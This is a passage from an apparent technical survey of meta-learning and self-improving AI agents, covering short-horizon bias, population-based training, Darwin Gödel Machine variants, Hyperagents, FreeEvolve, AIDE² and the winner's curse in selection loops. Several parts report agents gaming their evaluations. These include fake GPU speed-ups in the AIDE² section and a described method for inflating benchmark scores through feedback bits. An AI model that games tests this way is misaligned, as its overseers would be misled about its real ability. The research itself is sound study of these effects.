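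Wu and colleagues found the same behaviour in neural networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they tuned an initial step size and a decay rate for horizons between 100 and 20,000 updates. After 20,000 updates, the schedule tuned for 100 had a training loss over a thousand times higher than the one tuned for all 20,000, although the gap in classification errors was smaller. An online version, which looked five updates ahead during training, also cut the step size to very small values. When they removed the noise by using a single batch for each look-ahead, the step sizes became so large that training was unstable.

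A better outer search does not help, because it finds the optimum of the wrong objective more reliably. In early trials, a weak outer search sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to train well. Learned update rules are also exposed to the bias, since a rule can shrink its updates over time even without an explicit step size. DiscoRL's meta-gradients, for example, covered 20 updates at a time.

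Each score takes more compute when the horizon is longer. Five million updates are enough for 50,000 scores at a horizon of 100, but only 250 at a horizon of 20,000. Longer runs can also give noisier information about η, because random differences between two runs have more time to accumulate. Long chains of updates are sometimes chaotic, so a tiny change in η leads to a very different final network.

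### Long horizons from short windows

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) presents a way to update η after every short window without ignoring later effects. Ordinary evolution strategies applied to short windows start every copy from the same agent in each window, so they miss any effect that a random change ε to η has after the window.

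In persistent evolution strategies, each copy keeps its own agent from one window to the next, along with the sum ξ of all the changes that this copy has received. The gradient estimate is the average over copies of

ξL/σ²

where L is the loss in the current window and σ is the standard deviation of the changes. Using ξ in place of the latest ε gives earlier changes credit for their effect on the current loss.

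Suppose changing η by ε₁ and ε₂ in two successive windows changes the loss in the second window by −3ε₁ + ε₂. Raising η in the first window then lowers this loss more than raising it in the second window increases it. Raising η equally in both windows changes the loss at a rate of −3 + 1 = −2, so η should go up. The ordinary method measures only the effect of ε₂, which is +1, and lowers η. The persistent method multiplies the loss by ε₁ + ε₂, and because the two changes are independent, the product averages −2, the correct rate.

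Vicol and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment of Wu and colleagues with training runs of 5,000 updates, divided into windows of 10 or 100 updates. Ordinary evolution strategies found a poor schedule, while the persistent version found a good one. They also trained a learned optimiser over runs of 1,000 updates with windows of only four. The persistent version reached lower losses and varied less between starting points.

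With four-update windows, the outer loop can adjust η 250 times during one 1,000-update run. Each copy must store its own ξ, which has one entry per meta-parameter. The estimates can also become noisier, because ξ accumulates random changes whether or not they affected the current loss. When Vicol and colleagues split the sequence in a language-modelling task into more windows, the variance fell at first and then grew in proportion to the number of windows. For differentiable losses, adding the exact gradient from the latest window reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. The estimates still contain an error because each agent's current state depends on older values of η, so the outer loop must change η slowly.

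Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, instead gave the outer loop a target from further ahead:

1. Train the agent for K updates with the current rule.
2. Continue for some further updates, and finish with an ordinary gradient step on the agent's own objective. The resulting agent is the target.
3. Hold the target fixed, and adjust η so that the first K updates end closer to it.

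The meta-gradient passes only through the first K updates, so the extra updates add computing time but not the memory needed to differentiate through them. On the parabola x²/2 with η = 0.1 and K = 1, one update moves x from 1 to 0.9, and nine more bring it to 0.35, which becomes the target. Reaching that target in one update requires η = 0.65. If the outer loop moves η there and repeats the procedure, the new target is almost zero. A step size of 1 reaches zero in one update and is the best value for this task.

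The method set a new Atari record for agents that learn without a model of the environment when it appeared. Its theoretical guarantee assumes no noise and small changes to η, and it covers only improvement in performance after K updates, not at the end of the agent's lifetime. The target also comes mostly from the rule that the outer loop is trying to improve. If that rule stops making progress soon after those K updates, the target is hardly any better than what the agent has already reached.

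### Greedy copying in population-based training

In population-based training (PBT), the horizon is the interval between comparisons. Dalibard and Jaderberg report in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) that when PBT tunes the learning rate by current validation accuracy, it lowers the rate from the start because this raises accuracy at once. Good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for a significant part of training. PBT doesn't always lower the rate from the start. In the translation experiment of Jaderberg and colleagues, the rate rose at first.

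Dalibard and Jaderberg split the population into one group that selects greedily by current performance and others that select by rate of improvement. If both kept their pace, a network at 70% accuracy that gains 2 points per interval would take three intervals to overtake one at 74% that gains half a point. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* argues that this is a strong assumption and that the best way to judge long-term performance is to measure it directly. It therefore compares members within each group at different intervals. Groups with short intervals capture quick gains, and those with long intervals give slower strategies time to work.

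Longer intervals between comparisons leave fewer rounds of selection. A run of 200 million steps allows 40 rounds if a group's members are compared every 5 million steps, but only four if they are compared every 50 million. With so few rounds, only a few changes of settings can be tried in each lineage, so it is useful to run other groups alongside whose members are compared more often.

### Scoring a self-modifying agent by its descendants

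A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, and it can edit the code of its own harness to produce a modified child. Repeated edits create a family tree, and the outer loop must choose which agent produces the next child. Two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), favour agents with high scores on programming tests. But an agent can score well on these tests and still produce poor modifications.

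Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, score each potential parent by the pooled success of its whole subtree:

(tests passed by the agent and all its descendants) / (tests taken by the agent and all its descendants)

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 60, while B passes 5 of 10 and its descendants 40 of 60. A has the better score of its own, but the subtree scores are 26/70, or 0.37, for A and 45/70, or 0.64, for B, so B is the better parent. The machine draws a random value for each agent from the range of success rates that its results make plausible, and expands the agent with the highest draw. Early in a search, A would get the higher draw about two times in three if only the agents' own results counted, but with subtree results B gets it more than 99% of the time.

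To test the score, Wang and colleagues defined an agent's later success as the best average result among its descendants. To avoid circularity, they computed the subtree score without the agent's own tests and without the branch that contained the best descendant. The table shows the correlations with later success, with more weight on predictions based on more tests.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
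|---|---|---|
| Own score, in DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Own score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Subtree score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without the weighting, the subtree score's correlation was 0.51 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.87 on Polyglot, so its lead on the first benchmark was much smaller. Some of the correlation may also come from the search itself, because the search expands high-scoring subtrees more often, and a larger subtree has more chances to contain one very good result.

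After 800 test runs, the best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks, compared with 53.3% for DGM, a difference of two tasks, and 50.0% for SICA. The new system used 517 processor-hours, less than half of DGM's 1,231. The subtree score does not explain all of this difference, because the new system also ran many steps in parallel and could stop testing a weak child early, whereas DGM tested every child on a series of tasks. In a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

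Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, kept the subtree score for choosing parents. In their programming experiment, a search that combined this score with a fixed evaluator still stopped finding better agents partway through its run.

Pooling makes the score less noisy, cutting the standard error from about 0.16 with 10 tests to 0.06 with 70. But it mixes the parent's contribution with the effects of every later edit. Because the score is an average, one excellent child among many poor ones may also go unnoticed. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each group by its best member. Wang and colleagues reduce it by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. The extra evidence also comes late, since B's 60 additional results exist only because the system had already created and tested B's descendants. A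 new agent has no descendants, so its subtree score is the same as its own score.

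## Systems that edit their own method of improvement

A self-modifying coding agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at rewriting itself, so the subtree score also counts its descendants' results. People who discuss self-improving systems often treat these two kinds of progress as one and predict that it will accelerate.

### Three claims and their evidence

Comparing the starting and final agents on held-out tasks, with equal budgets, is enough to show that a system gets better at its tasks. Even a fixed outer loop can produce such a gain.

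To show that a system gets better at improving itself, researchers have to compare its original improver with the evolved one. They freeze both, give each the same starting agent and the same budget, and compare the best agents that each produces. The progress of a single run does not show whether the improver got better. If a system gains ten points in its first ten rounds and five in the next ten, its improver may have become worse, or it may have become better while the remaining errors became harder to fix.

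Showing that improvement speeds up requires a series of improvers, each of which helped build the next, with a gain per hour or per dollar that keeps rising along the series. A better improver does not guarantee faster progress. If a new improver works 20% faster but the next gain takes twice as much work to find, progress slows to 60% of its earlier pace.

### The regress argument

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, explain why a system might need to edit its own improver. An agent can change only in ways its improver proposes, so the weaknesses of a fixed, human-written improver limit every agent it produces. A higher-level improver could correct those weaknesses, but it would be fixed too, and adding another level only moves the limit up again. They therefore put the agent and its improver into one program that can edit all of its own code.

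A fixed improver that can write arbitrary code can already produce any program, so the case for revising the improver rests on how quickly and with how few resources a system can improve. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that revising the improver does not enlarge the set of problems that a system can solve in principle with the same resources. The proof does not limit how fast the system can improve, so whether a fixed improver holds a system back in practice is a question for experiments.

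Some part of every real system stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues name the hardware, the environment in which the program runs, and the objective as fixed parts. Schmidhuber argues that full self-improvement will require hardware that improves itself too.

### Rules for keeping an edit

A program that can edit itself can damage itself, so it needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s, could generate, change and test its own problem-solving heuristics. But its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

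Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, requires a proof. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that

E[u | rewrite now] > E[u | keep the current program]

where u is the utility the machine will collect in the future. Keeping the current program includes continuing to look for a better rewrite, so the proof also has to show that waiting would not be better.

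Such a proof needs axioms that describe the machine, its environment and the effect of the rewrite on future utility. For a coding agent, the proof might have to show that a new prompt will help a language model fix more bugs in software it has not seen. Nobody has axioms from which this follows, so a stronger theorem prover would not help. The machine would also have to pass up every useful rewrite whose benefit it could not prove.

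The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s, relies on measured reward. It is for an agent that lives once and never starts over. The agent's policy is a probability distribution over programs, and some of those programs modify the policy, including the way it makes further modifications. Let R be the total reward up to the present time t, and let Rᵢ be the total up to time tᵢ, when the agent made the ith modification that still survives. At each check, the algorithm requires

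R/t < (R − R₁)/(t − t₁) < (R − R₂)/(t − t₂) < …

Reward per unit of time must be higher since each surviving modification than since the one before it. If this condition is not met, the algorithm undoes the latest modification and checks again.

Suppose an agent has collected a reward of 250 by time 200. It made one modification at time 100, when its total was 100, and another at time 150, when its total was 190. Its average reward is 1.25 over its whole life, 1.5 since time 100, and 1.2 since time 150. The algorithm undoes the modification from time 150 and keeps the one from time 100.

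Because the measurement always runs up to the present, an early modification gets credit for later gains that it made possible. This avoids much of the short-horizon bias described in the previous section. However, the agent lives only once, so the method cannot compare how it would have done with and without a modification. If the environment becomes easier just after a harmful modification, the method may keep that modification. Schmidhuber reports that the method worked well in challenging experiments.

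### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the proof with a benchmark test. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of the working agents it has produced. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each round goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give a language model the parent's code, the log of an attempt at a task and the test results, and ask for one general improvement.
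3. Have the parent make that change to its own code.
4. Test the child on programming tasks. On the Polyglot benchmark, it tries 10 tasks, and 50 more if it solves over 40% of the first ones.
5. Add the child to the archive if it still works.

The archive lets the search return to an agent that looked mediocre when it first appeared. Zhang and colleagues use a rule for choosing parents that is similar to the DGM's. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

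1/(1 + exp(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, m is the average score of the best three agents, and n is the number of working children it already has. If m is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker one.

People wrote the prompt in step 2, and the DGM cannot change it. The DGM can still get better at improving itself, because making the change in step 3 is a programming task and selection favours agents that program well. This works only if the benchmark measures the skill that self-modification requires. Zhang and colleagues give poetry as a counterexample, since an agent that writes better poems is not necessarily better at editing its own code.

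### Hyperagents: an improver that can rewrite itself

A hyperagent is one Python program with two parts. A task agent solves the task, and a meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. Zhang and colleagues combined hyperagents with the DGM's archive and called the result DGM-H.

The first hyperagent was simple. Its task agent sent the task to a language model once and returned the reply. Its meta agent had a command line, a file editor, the earlier evaluation results, and a single instruction to modify any part of the code. Later versions could change the prompts, tools, memory, control flow and number of calls to the model. The language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, partly to prevent agents from gaming their evaluation.

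The main experiment trained each hyperagent on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In reward design, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent wrote a new reward function to train the robot to raise its torso as high as possible. Each method had five runs of 100 rounds, and the table gives the median score on held-out tasks.

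| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting score of 0.0 for paper review makes the gain look larger than it is. The starting agent did not give its answers in the required format, so every answer counted as wrong. In one logged case, an agent that accepted 99% of the papers had an accuracy of 49%, so guessing would score about 0.5. Compared with guessing, the gain is about 0.2. An earlier human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630. The standard error on 100 test papers is about 0.045.

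The format problem also affects the ablations. The frozen meta agent was the simple first version, and in most of its runs even the best agent scored zero on paper review. The ablation therefore shows that a self-editing improver beats a very basic one. The DGM with the rewritten prompt is a stronger baseline, and DGM-H's lead over it was not statistically significant in either task. Self-editing replaced the work of adapting the prompt by hand, but did not clearly produce better results.

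Zhang and colleagues report that the full system, DGM-H, outperformed the original DGM and both ablations (p < 0.05). If their test compared five pairs of runs, a p-value that low would require a one-sided test and a DGM-H win in every pair.

The obvious solution in reward design is to reward height directly, which trains a robot to stand as tall as it can and scores 0.348. The agents from DGM-H almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, although nothing in the walking task had taught them to do this. DGM-H had no advantage on programming tasks, where the DGM's assumption holds. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the original DGM's rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

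Some meta agents modified their own code to keep a record of scores across generations. Others began storing notes on what had worked, such as a note that an earlier correction had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers. One version planned large changes when more than five rounds remained and only safe fixes near the end. Another checked whether the task agent gave the same answer to nearly every paper.

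### Moving the improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues also compared meta agents directly, using a measure called improvement@50. They froze each meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents from a given starting agent, and picked the agent with the best validation score. Improvement@50 is that agent's test score minus the starting agent's.

For this test they chose a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier DGM-H runs on paper review and reward design, choosing the one whose descendants had improved most over it and giving less weight to distant descendants. They then moved both parts of that hyperagent to the new task, or moved one part and reset the other to its initial version.

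| Part moved to the new task | The five runs, from lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Only the task agent | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Every run with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54. Only one of the ten runs without a transferred agent came close to that. Agents from the DGM with the rewritten prompt produced no gain on the new task when they served as improvers. These results are good evidence that the evolved meta agents were better improvers than the original, and that their skill was not specific to reviewing papers or training robots.

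The size of the difference is harder to interpret because the starting agents again scored zero for answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain comes from the task agent learning to give valid grades. An ordinary DGM-H run that started from scratch also learned to grade, reaching 0.610 after 200 rounds. Runs of the same length that started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is no clear sign that improvements accumulated from one task to the next.

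The gain was smaller from a stronger starting point. When Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader for this benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search.

In a side experiment, the agents could also edit the rule for choosing parents, which started out random. In every run they reinvented versions of a classic formula that balances high scores against little-tried options. The average score over paper review and reward design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the edited rules and 0.532 with the hand-made rule, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

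Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They also measured progress against the number of rounds rather than the amount of computation, and evolved agents can make more model calls per round than the original agent could.

### FreeEvolve: the method as a text file

*FREEEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) stores its method of improvement as written instructions in a file called an evolution skill. The coding agent Claude Code uses these instructions to improve another agent's harness. Within a time limit, Claude Code decides which tasks to run, how often to repeat a test, which versions to develop and when to stop.

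In an outer loop, a second copy of Claude Code improves the skill file by editing it, running complete improvement campaigns with each version, and examining the resulting agents. This second copy follows its own skill file, which starts out identical but never changes, so FreeEvolve has only two levels of improvement, and the method used at the top level is fixed.

Kong and colleagues compared improvers by giving the original skill and the evolved skill the same fresh agent and the same budget. As a control, they had a language model rewrite the original skill without giving it any experimental results. The scores are percentages on held-out tasks.

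| Benchmark | Fresh agent | Original skill | Rewritten without data | Evolved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (customer service at a bank) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 47.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 59.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) | 61.0 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 70.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 80.9 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 83.1 |

The original skill added at most 1.1 points, while the evolved skills added 2.2 to 13.8. The control makes it less likely that better wording alone explains the difference. The evolved skills contained more specific rules, such as choosing the next tests based on recent failures and confirming a gain only after a test that uses little compute looks promising. When Kong and colleagues forced the evolved skill to run every test on the full set of τ³-bench training tasks, the held-out score fell from 47.1 to 39.1.

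Each result comes from a single search, and a second search might produce a better or worse skill. Kong and colleagues tested each finished agent three times, but this measures only how much one agent's score varies between tests. The 2.2-point gain on Terminal-Bench is smaller than the standard deviation of either of the two scores.

A skill evolved on τ³-bench worked well on both puzzle benchmarks. It scored 64.3 on ARC-AGI-2, higher than the skill evolved on that benchmark, but its 76.5 on Terminal-Bench was below the original skill's score. A skill evolved on τ³-bench and Terminal-Bench together outscored the original on every benchmark.

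Kong and colleagues also compared the best agents from complete searches. FreeEvolve scored highest on three benchmarks, including τ³-bench, where it scored 51.7 and Hyperagents scored 36.8. On Terminal-Bench, GEPA, which evolves prompts in a fixed search loop, had the highest mean score at 84.7, while FreeEvolve and Hyperagents both scored 82.5. However, FreeEvolve had 24 hours on five machines, while the other methods stopped after five rounds without improvement, which took 7 to 12 hours on τ³-bench.

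### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, improves an agent that itself improves programs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner loop in which this research agent repeatedly edits code to raise a score, such as the accuracy of a model it trains. An outer loop rewrites the agent and accepts a rewrite only if it raises the average score over a set of tasks, measured on data the agent never sees. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, so a gain has to come from using the money better.

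In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco agent. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749, so about 60% of the gain brought the agent up to a level human developers had already reached.

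Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents from two points in the run on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, %) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
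| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the human-built one on ALE-Bench. On FML-Bench the two were level, and on MLE-Bench the gap was little more than the standard error. The weather result is striking because the search had included nothing like it, but it comes from three runs on a single task.

Most of the changes would be familiar to engineers who build such agents. The starting agent always continued from its best solution and put its full history into every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution and replaces the full history with a short summary, making prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Under a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

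Other changes had little to do with better research. A rule against picking solutions with lucky scores never changed a choice in the held-out runs. Another edit fixed a scoring script that failed completely whenever one test case failed, so some of the rise in score may come from that fix.

The final agent also cheated less. In 38 tests with code for graphics processors, Srikanth and colleagues checked whether an agent's speed-up, measured in isolation, survived in real training. The speed-up mostly disappeared or the code crashed in 55% of cases for the starting agent, 39% for the human-built agent and 32% for the final agent.

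Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted agent becomes the one that the next round edits. But the human-built agent did the editing throughout the main run, so the results so far show that a fixed improver can produce a better research agent.

To find out whether the new agent was also a better improver, they ran what they call an ignition test. The step-47 agent and the human-built agent each controlled the outer loop in three 50-step runs, starting from the same research agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The step-47 agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, a difference that would matter if more runs confirmed it. With three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

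### The language model stays the same

Hyperagents, FreeEvolve and AIDE² edit the harness and leave the weights of their language models unchanged. They can change how an agent searches, remembers and checks its work, but not the algorithm that trained the model. In this respect they differ from DiscoRL and the other searches for update rules.

The frozen model also limits the improver, because better instructions for running a search help little if the model cannot follow them well. When Kong and colleagues ran FreeEvolve on τ³-bench with Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the improver, the held-out score fell from 33.3 to 32.2. With the much stronger Opus 4.8, it reached 51.7.

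A good harness can partly make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash with the final AIDE² harness scored 1,858, while the stronger Fable 5 with the starting harness scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

Some researchers train the model itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes Frontis-MA1, a model trained on the results of running its own machine-learning programs. But the review finds that AI research agents' progress on research tasks has not yet led to lasting gains in the mechanism that produces improvements.

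## Why the selected candidate's score is too high

The searches described so far keep a candidate because it scored well, and every score depends partly on luck. A coding agent may get test tasks that happen to suit it, and a learning rule may get favourable random numbers in its training runs. Choosing the highest score favours lucky candidates as well as good ones, so on average the winner's score overstates its true quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs even when no candidate cheats and later tasks come from the same source as the selection tasks.

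### How large the error is

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived the size of the error for a loop that proposes K candidates and picks the best. Each measured score is the sum of two parts:

measured score = true quality + noise

Suppose true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation e. If both are normally distributed and independent, measured scores have standard deviation

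σ = √(s² + e²)

The highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution is κ_K on average, which is 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. The winner's measured score is therefore κ_K σ above the average candidate's. The real part of this lead depends on the reliability of the scores,

h² = s²/(s² + e²)

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. A candidate that scores d points above the average is truly better by only h²d on average. So the winner's true lead is h²κ_K σ, and the expected overstatement is

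(1 − h²) κ_K √(s² + e²)

Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

The noise shrinks as the number of test items n grows, because e² = v/n, where v is the variance each item contributes. Hu and Tang scored each new version of an instruction on the same items as the current one. Only items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong add noise to this comparison, so v is roughly the share of such items. This share was about 0.03 to 0.2 in their runs. The table uses v = 0.05, s = 2 percentage points and K = 4. All values in it except h² are in percentage points.

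| Test items | Noise e | Reliability h² | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With 16 items the winner looks much better than with 256, but is actually worse.

Testing more candidates makes the overstatement larger. Testing 16 candidates on 16 items each takes the same 256 evaluations as testing four candidates on 64 items each. The formula gives the winner a true lead of 1.2 points in both cases, but the overstatement is 9.3 points with 16 candidates and 2.3 points with four.

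The candidate that beats the others can still be worse than the current version. If new versions are 5 points worse than the current one on average, then with 16 items the highest-scoring of four candidates looks 1.1 points better than the current version but is really 4.3 points worse. With 256 items it looks 2.5 points worse, so the loop will usually reject it.

In practice, the candidates share some of the noise because they all face the same current version. If that version was lucky on the test items, every candidate looks too weak by the same amount, and the same candidate still wins. Hu and Tang's full model therefore computes the reliability from the noise specific to each candidate, which made up about half the variance in their runs.

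### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting messages from bank customers and solving school maths problems. In each generation, the language model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. They also scored these versions on 600 items that were not used in the search.

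The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence such as "Classify the question." After that, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the one they would replace, depending on the model and task. On average, new versions scored 0.2 to 13.5 points lower.

When the winner was chosen using 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the other candidates was real. The statistical model predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points across nine combinations of model, task and software, and test sets of 8 to 256 items. Its predictions were too high when a few rewrites were disastrous, because it assumes a normal distribution, which does not allow for such outliers.

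Hu and Tang then ran a second study that they had planned in advance. Each loop ran for 20 generations, used the same selection set throughout, and accepted the best new version whenever it scored higher than the current one, a rule called greedy acceptance that most such systems use. The final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

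A larger selection set sometimes led to a better candidate as well as a more accurate score. On question classification, the smallest model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256. The size of the set made no clear difference on the maths problems. On the bank messages, loops with 16 items showed a gain of 12.5 points on the selection set, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

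GEPA, the prompt optimiser that did well against FreeEvolve on Terminal-Bench, also has inflated internal scores. Hu and Tang started GEPA from a strong program it had written earlier. With 16 validation items, it measured a 25-point improvement on both the questions and the bank messages, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, it measured gains of 3.0 and 3.7, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The larger set did not reliably produce better programs, because with 16 items GEPA could try about ten times as many programs for the same number of evaluations. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this inflation does not affect them.

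### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

A loop could demand stronger evidence before it replaces the current version. Hu and Tang tried three such rules:

- a significance test on the items where the two versions differ;
- a threshold calibrated on earlier runs, where they had measured how good new versions usually are;
- choosing the best version on half of the items and accepting it only if it also wins on the other half.

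None of these alternatives beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and the split test 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on question classification with the two models tested.

The significance test did so badly because it rejects most real improvements along with the false ones. With 16 items and the usual 5% level, the smallest net gain that can pass is five items, a measured gain of 31 percentage points, and only if no item changes from right to wrong.

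Hu and Tang also derived the best threshold for a single decision with independent noise. If new versions change quality by μ on average, the loop should accept one only if its measured gain is greater than

−μe²/s²

In the example above, where μ is −5 points, this comes to 39 points with 16 items and 2.4 points with 256. A stricter rule prevents bad replacements, but with 16 items it prevents nearly all replacements.

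Reusing the items may also make greedy acceptance stricter than it seems. A version that won partly through luck keeps its lucky score on those items, and the next version has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 items, when a new version replaced one that had itself won an earlier round, the measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh items. This is consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate the cause. In one setting they drew new items in every generation, and this did not raise the final gain.

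Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items that the loop never uses for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses in total. But an error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, so measuring an improvement of a few points takes a few hundred items.

All of these experiments used short instructions and automatically marked tasks. An agent that uses tools may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. This adds noise to the scores, so the formula predicts a larger winner's curse if the true differences between candidates stay the same.

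### One test set, many rounds

The formula covers a single decision on fresh items. When a search reuses its items, earlier results also shape later candidates, which can then overfit to those items. Even a reply of "better" or "not better" gives the search one bit of information about them.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, a study of programs that recognise the configuration they are tested on, Gallego (2026) describes how a search could exploit those bits. Suppose a test has 1,000 items that fall into 100 equally common groups, and a program earns half marks on every item. The search arranges the groups in 50 pairs. For each pair, it submits a version of the program that earns full marks on one group, no marks on the other and half marks elsewhere. That version outscores the original only if the favoured group happens to have more items in the test than the other group.

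After 50 such comparisons, the search can build a program that favours the larger group in every pair. Its true quality is still 50%, because the groups are equally common outside the test. A pair has about 20 test items, however, and a typical split is 12 to 8, so the program scores about 59% on the test. With k comparisons and N items, the inflation in this example is about

0.4√(k/N)

Four times as many comparisons double it, and four times as many items halve it.

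Gallego also proves an upper limit that grows in the same way. With probability 1 − β, no tested candidate's score is more than r above its true quality, where

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2N))

Here B is the range of possible scores and k is the number of bits of feedback. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Scores have a fixed minimum and maximum.
- The test items are independent draws from the population that defines true quality.
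- The search learns about the items only through the feedback.
- The feedback has a finite number of possible values.

With k bits there are at most 2^k different sequences of feedback, so the search could propose at most 2^(k+1) different programs. The list of these programs is fixed before anyone draws the test items. For each program on it, the chance of a score that is r too high falls exponentially with Nr². Adding up these chances proves the limit.

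If the search receives one bit of feedback in each of ten rounds, it takes about 530 test items to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the selected candidate's measured score differs from its true score by at most one tenth of the score range. If the search instead receives numerical results, such as three 64-bit numbers per round, the same guarantee takes about 67,000 items.

Inflation in ordinary searches is usually far below the limit. In Hu and Tang's second study, the mistakes given to the model came from separate items, so the selection set influenced the search only through which version won. Each generation had five possible outcomes, because the loop could accept one of four versions or none, so twenty generations gave about 46 bits of information. With 256 items, the formula allows inflation of up to 26 points, compared with the 1 to 5 points they observed. With 16 items, the limit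 is larger than the whole range of scores, so it doesn't restrict the inflation at all.

Studies of older benchmarks also found less overfitting than in the worst case. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examined submissions to a machine-learning contest on Kaggle and found little overfitting to the public leaderboard.

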